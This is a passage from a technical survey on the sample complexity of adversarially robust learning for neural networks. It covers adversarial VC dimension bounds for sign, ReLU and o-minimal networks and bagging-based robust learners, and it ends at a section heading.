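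The claimed bound of order |E| log |E| may still be true for sign networks, but it is unproved because the inequality in the proof fails. A network with 2m hidden neurons on the line has 6m + 1 weights, so its ability to shatter m examples is consistent with the bound.

### The same failure in digital circuits

A closely related problem arises in digital circuits. Circuit theorists add a third value, u, for a signal that might be 0 or 1 when a gate reads it. *On the Complexity of Hazard-Free Formulas* (2024) defines a hazard as an input on which the circuit outputs u even though it would give the same answer however the unstable signals settled to 0 or 1. The circuit "x or not x" has a hazard at x = u. There, "not x" is also u, and an OR gate with two unstable inputs outputs u, although the correct answer is 1 whether x is 0 or 1.

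The output neuron sign(u₁ + u₂ + 1) is an OR gate, and the opposed pair acts as x and "not x". Each gate alone is exact, meaning that it outputs u only when its answer depends on how the unstable inputs settle. A circuit built from such gates is not necessarily exact. *On the Complexity of the Evaluation of Transient Extensions of Boolean Functions* (2010) states the same for a richer model, in which a signal may change several times before it settles.

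Circuit designers can remove hazards by rewriting the circuit. *On the complexity of hazard-free circuits* (2017) defines the exact three-valued version of a Boolean function, which outputs u only when setting the u inputs to 0 or 1 in different ways gives different answers. David Huffman was the first to show how to build a formula that computes this version for every Boolean function, but the formula's size can be of order √n·3ⁿ for n inputs.

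Rewriting the upper layers would not fix the 2019 proof. An OR gate correctly outputs u when its two inputs are unstable independently of each other, because both could be 0. In the network, however, the two hidden neurons receive the same x, and with the opposed pair no single x makes both output −1. The values (⊥, ⊥) omit this dependence between the first-layer neurons, and no circuit that receives only those values can recover it.

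### Reachable patterns

A correct proof needs more information than whether each hidden neuron's corrupted output is +1, −1 or ⊥. Let R(x) be the set of reachable patterns, meaning the hidden-layer output vectors that the adversary can produce by moving x within U(x). At x = 0, the opposed pair has R(0) = {(−1, +1), (+1, +1), (+1, −1)}, and the matching pair has R(0) = {(−1, −1), (+1, +1)}. The corrupted output of the network is +1 if the upper layers give +1 on all of R(x), −1 if they give −1 on all of it, and ⊥ otherwise. R(x) is therefore enough to determine the network's corrupted output, whereas the corrupted neurons show only which coordinates vary within R(x).

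Suppose the network has two inputs, U(x) is a disc, and the boundaries of two hidden neurons are lines that both pass through it. If the lines cross inside the disc, they cut it into four pieces, and the adversary can reach all four sign vectors. If they cross outside the disc, there are only three pieces, and one sign vector is out of reach. The corrupted hidden vector is (⊥, ⊥) in both cases. Whether the lines cross inside the disc depends on the weights of both neurons together, so it can't be determined by counting the behaviours of each neuron separately.

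The perturbation set for a second-layer neuron is R(x), whose shape varies with x. For the opposed pair, R(5) contains only (+1, −1), because the adversary cannot reach either boundary from x = 5, while R(0) contains three vectors. Because of this variation, the halfspace theorem does not apply above the first layer.

The shapes would be manageable if the first-layer weights were fixed. With k hidden neurons, R(x) contains at most 2^k vectors, and usually far fewer. In d dimensions, k hyperplanes divide the space into at most

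C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, d)

regions, where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from k, and each region has one sign vector. For 100 hidden neurons reading two inputs, this comes to 5,051 vectors out of about 10³⁰ conceivable ones.

If every R(x) has at most M vectors, then which of m examples are safe depends only on the labels that the upper layers give to at most mM hidden vectors. If the upper layers have E₂ weights, these labels can form at most (emM)^E₂ patterns, so shattering requires m ≤ E₂ log₂(emM). The adversary affects this bound only through M, which is inside the logarithm. For a single output neuron above the 100 hidden neurons in the example, the limit on m rises from about 1,180 without an adversary to about 2,530 with one. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) proves a more general result. If the robust loss class has VC dimension v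 when each perturbation set is a ball, it has dimension at most of order v log(vk) when each set is a union of up to k balls.

But a learner also chooses the first-layer weights, and every change to them can change the sets R(x₁), …, R(xₘ). To finish the proof, one would have to bound the number of different lists of reachable sets the first layer can produce on m examples. Multiplying that number by (emM)^E₂ would then bound the number of patterns of the whole network. The 2019 proof in effect replaces the number of lists with a count of corrupted hidden vectors, which can be much smaller. In the example with m pairs of neurons, there is one list of corrupted vectors but at least 2^m lists of reachable sets.

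### A bound for certified error

We can still prove something with the neuron-by-neuron count if we make the adversary stronger. For each neuron that receives a ⊥ input, this adversary replaces the ⊥ with the worst value, independently of all the other ⊥ neurons. The same ⊥ neuron can therefore count as +1 for one later neuron and −1 for another. A later neuron outputs +1 if its score is positive for every way of filling in the ⊥ inputs, −1 if its score is negative for every way, and ⊥ otherwise.

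The adversary's real options are always among these, so if the final output under the relaxed rule is the true label, the example is safe. The reverse does not hold: the relaxed rule gives ⊥ for the opposed pair at 0, although the network always outputs +1 there. The probability that the relaxed output differs from the true label is therefore a certified error, an upper bound on the robust error. (Interval bound propagation, a common way to certify networks, uses the same kind of relaxation. It keeps one interval for each neuron, and as *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) explains, the errors accumulate from layer to layer.)

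Under this rule, each layer's three-valued outputs depend only on those of the layer below, so growth functions multiply. Baum and Haussler's step, in which choosing one neuron's behaviour fixes the next neuron's inputs, is valid again. We still need to count the behaviours of one later neuron with k inputs, weights w and threshold b.

Describe its j-th input by two numbers. Let cⱼ be −1, 0 or +1 for the values −1, ⊥ and +1, and let rⱼ be 1 if the input is ⊥ and 0 if it is not. A ⊥ input with weight wⱼ can raise or lower the score by |wⱼ|. Leaving ties aside, the neuron outputs the label y for every way of filling in the ⊥ inputs exactly when

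y(w·c − b) − (|w₁|r₁ + … + |wₖ|rₖ) > 0.

The left side is linear in 2k + 1 numbers (the weights, their absolute values and the threshold), so the neuron is a halfspace in about 2k features and has VC dimension at most 2k + 1. If we again list every input with both labels, Sauer's lemma gives at most (em)^(2k+1) three-valued patterns on m inputs. For a first-layer neuron with d inputs, the halfspace theorem gives at most (em)^(d+1), provided U(x) has the same shape at every x.

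A neuron with k inputs has k + 1 weights including its threshold, so all the exponents together come to less than 2|E|. If the certified losses shatter m labelled examples, then 2^m ≤ (em)^(2|E|), and so

m ≤ 2|E| log₂(em).

A network with 1,000 weights can shatter at most about 32,900 examples in this sense, a little over twice the earlier 15,300 for ordinary classification. The VC dimension of the certified losses is therefore at most of order |E| log |E|, the same order that the 2019 paper claimed for the robust losses.

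With on the order of (|E| log |E| + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, the certified error on the training set is within ε of the true certified error for every network of the given architecture at once. So if a network trained by any method has a certified error of 3% on the training set, its robust error on new data is at most 3% + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. A learner that minimises certified error on the training set also gets within ε of the lowest certified error in the class.

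Applying the halfspace result one neuron at a time may not get near the lowest robust error, as robust PAC learning requires. The following data in the plane show a gap between the error this approach reaches and the lowest robust error, for an adversary who can move any point by a Euclidean distance of up to 1. The positive examples are (0, 1.2), (−12, −20) and (12, −20), and the negative examples are (0, −2.5) and (0, −20). All five are equally likely. The network has two hidden neurons, sign(2x₁ + x₂) and sign(−2x₁ + x₂), and an OR gate at the output. It outputs −1 only in a downward-opening wedge with its tip at the origin. Both negative examples are more than 1 from the edge of the wedge and all three positive examples are more than 1 from the wedge itself, so the network's robust error is zero.

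The certificate fails at (0, 1.2). This point is 1.2 from the tip of the wedge but only 0.54 from each of the two lines, because the lines continue upwards past the tip. Both hidden neurons are therefore ⊥, and the relaxed adversary sets both to −1.

No other choice of weights in this architecture certifies all five examples. The negative example (0, −20) lies on the segment between two positive ones, so the region labelled +1 cannot be convex. With two hidden neurons, it must then be a union of two halfplanes. The certificate accepts a positive example only if one of these halfplanes contains the whole disc of radius 1 around it. There are three positive examples, so one halfplane would have to contain two of the discs and everything between them. But the region between any two of the positive discs meets a disc around a negative example, so that example could not be certified. For instance,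 the segment joining (0, 1.2) and (−12, −20) passes within 1.83 of (0, −2.5), and discs of radius 1 overlap when their centres are less than 2 apart. The lowest certified error is therefore at least one fifth, while the lowest robust error is zero.

Adding a third hidden neuron, sign(x₂), removes the gap in this example. The point (0, 1.2) is more than 1 above this neuron's boundary and both negative examples are more than 1 below it, so an OR of all three neurons certifies every example. A certificate that treats neurons as independent may therefore need a larger network than robustness requires.

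Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, use the same relaxation for networks with real-valued outputs. They unfold the network into a tree of all the paths from input to output and let the adversary choose a separate perturbation for each path. For any loss that falls as the network's score for the correct label rises, the unfolded network's loss is at least the original network's worst-case loss. They use standard methods to bound the unfolded network's risk. This again gives an upper bound on robust error, but does not show that a learner gets close to the lowest robust error in the class.

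### ReLU neurons

Sign neurons at least produce finitely many output patterns on a finite set of inputs. A ReLU neuron outputs a real number and can produce infinitely many different outputs on a single input as its weight varies, so it has no finite growth function to put into the product. Baum and Haussler's 1989 theorem is likewise limited to neurons with two possible outputs, and they only conjectured that similar bounds hold for smooth activations.

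Qi and Wilder propose a definition of corruption that could apply to real-valued outputs. It keeps the output h(x) if the adversary cannot change it by more than a tolerance δ, and replaces it with ⊥ otherwise. This broader definition still does not restore the composition rule. Let U(0) = [−1, 1] again, and let the output neuron be sign(u₁ + u₂ − 1.5). If the hidden neurons are max{0, x} and max{0, −x}, their sum is |x|, which never exceeds 1, so the network always outputs −1. If both are max{0, x}, their sum can reach 2, so the adversary can flip the label. In both networks, each hidden neuron's output ranges from 0 to 1 and is replaced with ⊥ when δ = ½, so the corrupted hidden outputs do not determine whether the adversary can flip the label.

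The 2019 paper does not claim a result for ReLU networks. It explains that because a ReLU neuron outputs real numbers, "we cannot look at the AVC-dimension for a single neuron" (AVC stands for adversarial VC). It suggests trying an adversarial form of Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the functions in a class can match random signs on the training inputs and does not require two-valued outputs.

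The usual way to bound Rademacher complexity also removes one layer at a time, and an adversary disrupts it for a related reason. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* that the standard recursion treats the inputs to each layer as fixed once the earlier layers are fixed. With an adversary, those inputs also depend on the later layers. The most damaging perturbation for a network of l layers generally differs from the one for its first l − 1 layers, so the two sides of the recursion refer to different inputs.

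## Is the adversarial VC dimension of a network finite?

The adversarial VC dimension is finite for every fixed architecture built from standard parts, provided the adversary is confined to a norm ball. The proof expresses "the adversary can cause an error" as one formula about the whole network, rather than treating each neuron separately. Results from logic then show that such a formula cannot shatter arbitrarily many examples. In the formula, every neuron's output is computed from the same perturbed input, a constraint missing from the product argument.

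### Eliminating the adversary's move

Let θ be the list of a network's W weights and thresholds, and let f_θ(z) be its output score on input z. The adversary wins on a labelled example (x, y) when

there is a z in U(x) for which the sign of f_θ(z) is not y.

"There is a z" is an existential quantifier. Tarski and Seidenberg proved that every formula with quantifiers built from polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers is equivalent to one of the same kind without quantifiers. For example, "there is a real z with z² + bz + c = 0" is equivalent to b² − 4c ≥ 0. *On maps which preserve semipositivity and quantifier elimination theory for real numbers* (2020) gives an accessible presentation of the theorem.

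For a halfspace and a Euclidean ball of radius ρ, we can eliminate z by hand. The distance formula shows that the adversary wins exactly when y(w·x − b) ≤ ρ‖w‖. To write this with polynomials only, we split it into two cases:

y(w·x − b) ≤ 0, or (w·x − b)² ≤ ρ²‖w‖².

Once z is eliminated, we can bound the VC dimension using a theorem from Goldberg and Jerrum's *Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers* (1995). Suppose k real numbers specify each member of a class, and a quantifier-free formula with s distinct polynomial conditions of degree at most D gives that member's value on any example. Then the VC dimension of the class is at most 2k log₂(8eDs).

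For m fixed examples, the formula involves ms polynomials in the k parameters, and the pattern of safe and lost examples depends only on their signs. With one parameter, each polynomial has at most D roots, so the signs can change at no more than msD points. With k parameters, the number of sign patterns is at most about (8eDsm/k)^k. This bound grows polynomially in m, so for large enough m it is less than the 2^m patterns that shattering requires.

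The halfspace formula has d + 1 parameters and two conditions of degree at most 4, so the theorem gives an adversarial VC dimension of at most about 15(d + 1). The exact value is d + 1, so the counting step overestimates it by a constant factor here.

### A cubic bound for halfspaces

When nobody has found a closed formula, a general elimination theorem has to do the work. *Algorithms in Real Algebraic Geometry* (2014), a survey, describes methods that remove a whole block of quantified variables in one step, where older methods remove them one at a time. *An Efficient Regularity Lemma for Semi-Algebraic Hypergraphs* (2024) states the result in a convenient form. Take a formula with s polynomials of degree at most D, in a quantified variables and b free ones. An equivalent quantifier-free formula exists with at most

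s^((a+1)(b+2)) · D^(O(ab))

polynomials, each of degree D^(O(a)). This is an enormous formula, but the VC bound depends only on the logarithm of its size, so the result is still polynomial in a and b.

*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to halfspaces in n dimensions. The general theorem gives a formula whose size has a logarithm of order n². Multiplying that logarithm by the number of parameters, 2n + 2, gives an upper bound of order n³ on the VC dimension.

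Unlike the robust loss used so far, their loss counts an error if the classifier disagrees with a target function anywhere in the ball. Under the usual definition, a threshold at 0 has a robust error on an example at 0.05 when shifts of up to 0.1 are allowed. Under their definition, it has no error if it is itself the target. Gourdeau's thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), illustrates when the choice matters. Photographs of boats and dogs are far apart, so the label should stay constant near each image, but a small change can turn a handwritten three into an eight. Besides labelled examples, training under this loss requires an oracle that reports whether the learner's classifier agrees with the target throughout the ball around a training point.

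The cubic bound is very loose. For 784-pixel images, n³ is about 482 million before multiplying by the unspecified constant, while d + 1 is 785. The two bounds apply to different losses, but Gourdeau and colleagues note that the losses coincide when a large enough margin separates the classes, and that the 2018 bound is then better because it is linear.

Most of the looseness in the bound comes from applying the general theorem to all n coordinates of the perturbation. A shortcut not in the paper reduces the bound to order n, even for the paper's loss. Let a and b be the weight vectors of the target and the classifier. Only the part of the perturbation in the plane spanned by a and b affects either score, so the adversary in effect chooses two numbers. Whether the adversary wins depends on ρ and five quantities: the two scores at x, the squared lengths ‖a‖² and ‖b‖², and the inner product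 a·b. Eliminating two variables from a formula in these quantities gives a formula whose size does not depend on n. Each of the five quantities is a polynomial of degree at most 2, so Goldberg and Jerrum's theorem gives a bound of a constant times n.

### ReLU networks

The score of a ReLU network is not a polynomial in z, but we can still describe it with polynomials by treating the hidden outputs as extra quantified variables. Let N be the number of hidden neurons, and let hᵢ be the output of neuron i, whose weighted sum is uᵢ. The formula says that there are a z and numbers h₁, …, h_N such that

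- z lies in the ball around x;
- for each i, either uᵢ > 0 and hᵢ = uᵢ, or uᵢ ≤ 0 and hᵢ = 0;
- the final score has the wrong sign for y.

Each uᵢ is a sum of products of weights with inputs or earlier hidden outputs, so every polynomial has degree at most 2. For a Euclidean ball there are about 3N polynomials. The quantified variables are z and the hᵢ, so a = N + d. The free variables are the weights and the labelled example, so b = W + d + 1. The weights must be included here. Gourdeau and colleagues count only the coordinates of x as free, which doesn't change the order for halfspaces, but a network can have far more weights than inputs.

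The logarithm of the eliminated formula's size is then of order W(N + d) log N, and Goldberg and Jerrum's theorem multiplies it by W. The adversarial VC dimension of a ReLU network is therefore at most of order

W²(N + d) log N.

Since W is at least as large as N and d, this is at most order W³ log W. The elimination and counting theorems are published, but the result for the robust loss of a ReLU network and the sharper bounds that follow are derived from them.

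### Sharper bounds from corners

If the adversary can change each input coordinate by up to ρ, U(x) is a box, and we can again eliminate z by hand. Fix which hidden neurons are on. The network is then an affine function of z, and the part of the box where those neurons are on and the others are off is a polytope. An affine function reaches its minimum and maximum over a polytope at corners. The adversary therefore wins exactly when, for some on/off pattern, the polytope has a corner with the wrong label. (At a score of exactly zero the tie rule applies.)

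A corner is a point where d hyperplanes meet. The candidates are the N neuron boundaries and the 2d faces of the box. Determinants of d or d + 1 hyperplanes determine whether d of them meet in one point, which side of every other hyperplane that point is on, and the sign of the score there. Counting the surface where the score is zero as one more hyperplane, each on/off pattern needs at most 2^(N+2d+2) determinants. There are 2^N on/off patterns, and with L layers of weights each determinant has degree at most (d + 1)L. By Goldberg and Jerrum's theorem, the adversarial VC dimension is at most

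2W [2N + 2d + 2 + log₂(8e(d + 1)L)],

which is of order W(N + d).

A network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons has 88,701 weights and thresholds. Ignoring constants, W²(N + d) log₂ N is about 6 × 10¹³ and W(N + d) is about 9 × 10⁷, while the ordinary upper bound of Bartlett and colleagues, WL log₂ W, is about 4 × 10⁶. The difference disappears for deep, narrow networks. If a network has at most ten inputs and ten neurons in every hidden layer, N + d is at most 10L, so the adversarial bound W(N + d) is of order WL, no worse than the ordinary bound.

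Corners also supply the count that was missing for sign networks, namely the number of different lists of reachable sets R(x₁), …, R(xₘ) that the first layer can produce. Let the first layer have k neurons, each reading all d inputs. A hidden vector is reachable when the corresponding cell of the box contains a point, and the cell's corners settle this. (If a boundary is excluded from the cell, at least one corner must lie strictly on the right side of it. The average of all the corners then satisfies every condition at once.) The determinants of d or d + 1 hyperplanes therefore determine R(x). For each example there are C(k + 2d + 1, d + 1) of them, with degree at most d + 1 in the k(d + 1) first-layer weights. Counting sign patterns as before, the number of lists is at most

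(8em · C(k + 2d + 1, d + 1) / k)^(k(d+1)).

We multiply this by (emM)^E₂, the bound for the upper layers, where E₂ is the number of weights in those layers and M is the largest number of vectors in any R(x). To shatter m points, the product must be at least 2^m, so the adversarial VC dimension of a sign network is at most of order d|E| log |E|.

For a fixed number of inputs, this bound is of order |E| log |E|, as claimed in the 2019 paper. A network with two inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output neuron has 401 weights. The bound on the number of examples it can shatter is about 5,570 without an adversary and 11,400 with one. For high-dimensional inputs, the proof leaves an extra factor of d.

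### Sigmoids and transformers

Many networks use functions that no finite set of polynomial conditions can describe. For example, the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and the attention layers of transformers both involve the exponential function. Logicians have a more general framework for such functions.

A *structure* on the real numbers is a collection of sets, called definable, that includes every set described by polynomial inequalities. It is closed under unions, intersections, complements, products and projection, which means dropping a coordinate. The structure is *o-minimal* if every definable subset of the line is a finite union of points and intervals. Adding the exponential function keeps the structure o-minimal, but adding the sine function on the whole line does not, because sine has infinitely many isolated zeros. Without o-minimality, the VC dimension can be infinite, as it is for the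 class of sine waves with adjustable frequency.

In any o-minimal structure, a family of sets described by one formula with finitely many real parameters has finite VC dimension. Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample Complexity*, use this fact to cover most modern architectures in one theorem. They check that the usual components are definable jointly in their inputs and weights, including convolutions, attention, normalisation, pooling and common activation functions. Any fixed finite arrangement of such components is then definable too. It follows that

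C(K + log(1/δ))/ε²

examples make training error and true error agree to within ε for all settings of the weights at once, however large the weights are. C is a universal constant, and K depends on the architecture.

The theorem assumes a fixed size and sequence length, so it covers recurrent networks only when they run for a fixed number of steps. It also requires trainable position encodings based on sine waves to have bounded frequencies. Kratsios and colleagues do not compute K or make any claim about how hard it is to minimise the training error.

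The finiteness theorem concerns ordinary error, but one more step extends it to an adversary. If one formula in the same structure describes which z belong to U(x), then the set of all (x, y, θ, z) for which z lies in U(x) and the network labels z incorrectly is definable. Dropping the coordinate z leaves the set of all (x, y, θ) on which the adversary wins, which is also definable because projections of definable sets are definable. The robust loss class is therefore a definable family with W parameters, and its VC dimension is finite.

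Norm balls such as the Euclidean and max-norm balls satisfy the condition on U. For a transformer, the ball must be in a space of real-valued inputs, such as image patches or word embeddings.

Every part of this argument has been published, but no paper appears to state the conclusion for networks. Kratsios and colleagues mention robust PAC learning as a direction for future work. Filmus and colleagues have a closely related result for strategic classification.

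The framework also limits the growth function. Usvyatsov (2019), in *On sample complexity of neural networks*, recalls a theorem that, for a definable family with W parameters, this function is at most a constant times m^W for m points. For the robust loss class, the exponent is still at most the number of weights, because z adds no parameters. However, the theorem gives no usable bound on the adversarial VC dimension, because the constant can be huge. Ordinary ReLU networks have the same limit on the exponent, yet their VC dimension can be of order WL log(W/L), which is well above W for deep networks.

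### Adversaries with finitely many moves

If each U(x) contains at most k points, the counting argument used for the layers above a fixed first layer works for any class. If the class has ordinary VC dimension v, shattering m examples requires 2^m ≤ (emk/v)^v, so the adversarial VC dimension is at most of order v log k for k ≥ 2. Montasser credits this bound to Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour.

The logarithm keeps the bound useful even when the adversary has many options. Suppose an adversary may replace one token in a text of 1,000 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000. Then U(x) contains about 50 million texts, and the adversarial VC dimension is at most about 32v.

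An adversary altering a digital image also has finitely many moves, but far more of them. If each of 784 pixels can shift by up to eight brightness levels in either direction, k is 17^784 and the bound is about 3,200v. In general, the logarithm of k grows in proportion to the number of pixels, so this approach also increases the bound by a factor of about d.

### When RERM succeeds

The adversarial VC dimension is finite for any fixed architecture with definable layers and a norm-ball adversary, so the bound of Sundaram and colleagues for robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM) applies. With enough examples, RERM comes within ε of the lowest robust error in the class on every distribution. For a ReLU network and a max-norm adversary, W(N + d) can replace the dimension in that bound. The guarantee requires minimising the robust training error exactly, so it does not cover adversarial training.

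This success requires both the network and the adversary to be well behaved. Hanneke and Shaeiri recall that for some classes of VC dimension 1, every proper learner fails against a suitable adversary, so a simple class is not enough if the perturbation sets are arbitrary. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* proves that every proper learner can fail even on halfspaces, when their boundaries are required to pass within a fixed distance of the origin. The proof uses perturbation sets that are intricate combinatorial unions, and the paper leaves open whether RERM succeeds when the class and the perturbation sets satisfy some joint regularity condition. One such condition is that both are definable in the same o-minimal structure.

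For sign and ReLU networks with unrestricted weights, a norm-ball adversary never lowers the VC dimension. If a network shatters a set of points, some choice of weights produces each labelling. Small changes to the thresholds ensure that no point lies on a boundary, so each labelling stays constant on small enough balls around the points. Multiplying the points by a large enough constant and dividing the first-layer weights by the same constant enlarges those balls to the adversary's radius. If every example's true label is now +1, the network errs under attack on exactly the points that the original labelling marked −1, so every pattern of errors is possible.

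The adversarial VC dimension of a sign network under a max-norm adversary is therefore at least its ordinary VC dimension and at most of order d|E| log |E|. For a ReLU network, the upper bound is of order W(N + d). It is not known where in these ranges the values lie, or whether an adversary ever raises the order of the VC dimension for wide networks with many inputs.

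## Can networks be learned robustly from as few examples as ordinary learning needs?

The adversarial VC dimension gives an upper bound on how many examples RERM needs, and for networks with many inputs it may be well above the ordinary VC dimension. However, two papers from August and September 2026 show that a majority vote of RERM classifiers needs only as many examples as ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. The result holds for every class of finite VC dimension and every choice of perturbation sets, so it covers networks.

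### A class that defeats every proper learner

The vote is improper, because it usually lies outside the class. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed that improper learning is sometimes necessary by building a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, however many examples it sees.

In one example, 300 points are all labelled +1, and their perturbation sets are balls that do not overlap. The class contains one classifier for each choice of 100 of these points. That classifier outputs −1 at a single spot inside the ball of each chosen point and +1 everywhere else, so an adversary can make it err on those 100 points and no others. No two classifiers output −1 at the same spot.

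The separate spots keep the VC dimension at 1, as in the real-line classes of Filmus and colleagues. But the robust losses are very rich, because the class contains a classifier for every choice of 100 failures.

Now let the data be uniform over 200 of the 300 points, chosen at random. The classifier that fails on the other 100 points has no robust errors. A learner that sees 100 examples can return a classifier that is robust on all of them, but that classifier must still fail on 100 other points. At least half of the points the learner has not seen are among the chosen 200, and it cannot tell which. On average, at least 50 of the failures are therefore on the chosen points, so the expected robust error is at least 1/4.

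The same argument with 3m points instead of 300 shows that, for every proper learner that sees m examples, there is a distribution on which its robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Montasser and colleagues then combine the classes for all m into one class, still of VC dimension 1, for which no sample size is enough for a proper learner to learn robustly.

An improper learner can succeed here by taking a majority vote of any three different classifiers from the class. The adversary can make each one err, but only at different points, because at most one of the three outputs −1 at any given point. The vote is therefore +1 everywhere and has no robust errors.

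A fixed network architecture with standard parts has a finite adversarial VC dimension against a norm ball, so RERM succeeds on it given enough examples. Montasser and colleagues left open whether proper learners for specific network classes need more examples than improper ones.

### The first improper learner

The 2019 paper also gave an improper learner that works for every class of finite VC dimension v. The learner runs RERM on every training subset of a certain size, of order v, which gives a finite pool of classifiers. It then uses boosting, which repeatedly shifts weight towards the cases that the current classifiers get wrong, to find a vote that is right on every perturbation of every training example. There can be infinitely many perturbations, but two are interchangeable if each classifier in the pool gives them both the same label, so the learner needs only one from each group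 of interchangeable perturbations.

The last step removes classifiers from the vote, and the number that must remain depends on the dual VC dimension v\*. This is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers exchanged, so it is the largest k for which some k classifiers in the class produce all 2^k combinations of labels as the input varies. Two lines can divide the plane into four regions, one for each combination of two labels. Three lines make at most seven regions, fewer than the eight combinations of three labels, so the dual VC dimension of halfplanes is 2.

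About v\* voters are enough, and each voter depends on about v training examples. The vote therefore depends on roughly v·v\* examples, yet it is robustly correct on all the other training examples. A classifier determined by so few examples is unlikely to fit the rest by chance, which gives a sample bound of order v·v\*/ε in the realizable setting, up to logarithmic factors.

Patrick Assouad proved in 1983 that v\* is less than 2^(v+1), and for some classes it equals 2^(v+1) − 1, which is about 2.1 million when v = 20. The 2019 bound can therefore grow exponentially with the VC dimension v. The learner also runs RERM about m^v times. The paper left open whether the dependence on v could be linear, and suggested looking at "bagging or other ensemble methods".

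### Voting over random subsets

Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains the same algorithm on many random resamples of the data and lets the resulting classifiers vote. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that bagging RERM answers the 2019 question. To produce one voter from m examples, the learner picks a random length t between m/4 and m − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t, and runs RERM on them. In the realizable setting, order

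(v + log(1/δ))/ε

examples are enough for the vote to have robust error at most ε.

An adversary attacking a single RERM classifier can choose a perturbation that this classifier mislabels, and that perturbation may change with every training sample. To make a vote fail, the adversary needs one perturbation that at least half the voters mislabel. Montasser's proof therefore assigns to each x the perturbation that RERM classifiers trained on random samples mislabel most often, or one that is nearly worst if no worst one exists. This assignment does not depend on any one sample, so once the perturbations are fixed, each voter can be treated as an ordinary classifier in an ordinary learning problem. A known bound for such problems shows that, on most examples, few voters mislabel the assigned perturbation.

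Hanneke and Shaeiri reached the same realizable bound independently, slightly later and by a different proof, and they also settled the agnostic setting. Their method, binomial bagging, keeps each training example with probability one half, runs RERM on the examples it keeps, and averages the outputs over all 2^m possible subsets. Let R\* be the lowest robust error in the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, their learner's robust error is at most

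R\* + C [ √(R\*(v + log(1/δ))/m) + (v + log(1/δ))/m ]

for a universal constant C. When R\* = 0, the square root vanishes and order (v + log(1/δ))/ε examples suffice. In general, order (v + log(1/δ))/ε² suffice. No learner can improve on these rates for every choice of perturbation sets, because one choice is U(x) = {x}, which is ordinary learning.

### The leave-one-out proof

In the realizable setting, the proof is short and works by counting leave-one-out errors. For each of the m examples in the sample, the learner trains on the other m − 1, and an error counts if the adversary can make it misclassify the example left out. Because all the examples come from the same distribution, the expected number of errors divided by m equals the learner's expected robust error when trained on m − 1 examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that the number of errors is at most 60v for every robustly realizable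 sample, however large.

A classical leave-one-out argument for ordinary learning fails when an adversary can perturb the test input. In that argument, the learner builds a graph from the training inputs and the test input, then uses the graph to make its prediction. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, point out that the learner now receives a perturbed test input, which is not drawn at random as the training inputs are. Different perturbations of the same input can also produce different graphs, and therefore different predictions. Binomial bagging avoids both problems because it fixes its whole classifier before the adversary chooses a perturbation.

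For each subset A of the m examples, let h_A be the classifier that RERM returns on A. Because the sample is realizable, h_A has no robust errors on the examples in A. Call example i *hard* if the vote of the classifiers h_A, over all subsets A that omit i, makes a robust error on example i, and let q be the number of hard examples.

1. For each hard example i, fix one perturbation zᵢ in U(xᵢ) that the vote mislabels. This is the witness for i, and it stays the same for the rest of the proof.
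2. Half of all 2^m subsets omit i, and at least half of those give a classifier that mislabels zᵢ. At least a quarter of all subsets therefore mislabel each witness, and an average subset mislabels at least q/4 of them.
3. No subset mislabels more than q witnesses. At least 1/16 of the subsets must therefore mislabel q/5 or more, since otherwise the average would be below q/5 + (1/16)(4q/5) = q/4.
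4. Every h_A is in the class. If q is greater than v, Sauer's lemma allows at most (eq/v)^v patterns of right and wrong answers on the q witnesses. Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors must then come from at least 2^m / (16(eq/v)^v) subsets.
5. If A contains example i, then h_A is right on all of U(xᵢ), including zᵢ. Every subset that produces the pattern in step 4 must therefore omit all the examples whose witnesses it gets wrong. There are at least q/5 of these, so at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets can produce the pattern.
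6. Comparing the two counts gives 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/v)^v. The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially, and the inequality fails once q reaches 60v. For v = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610.

Halfplanes have VC dimension 3, so a sample can contain at most 180 hard examples. With 18,000 examples, the expected robust error is at most 1%. (The constant 60 comes from simple counting and is probably far from the best possible.)

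This proof does not use the adversarial VC dimension, which counts patterns of robust errors. For those errors, the adversary may perturb the same example differently against each classifier, and this freedom makes the adversarial VC dimension large in the class with private spots. Once the proof has fixed the witnesses, it tests all 2^m classifiers at the same q inputs. Whether a classifier is right at a fixed input depends only on ordinary labels, so Sauer's lemma applies with the ordinary VC dimension.

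The vote makes it possible to fix the witnesses. If we used a single RERM classifier instead, a leave-one-out error on example i would mean only that one classifier, trained on all the other examples, is wrong at zᵢ. That is one subset out of 2^m, so there would be almost nothing to count in step 2.

The argument so far bounds only the expected error. To get a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri apply binomial bagging to the first t examples for every t from about m/4 to m − 1, then take a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. An earlier technique shows that these classifiers' average robust error is small with high probability. If the final vote mislabels some perturbation, at least half of the classifiers mislabel it, so the final robust error is at most twice the average.

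### When no classifier is perfect

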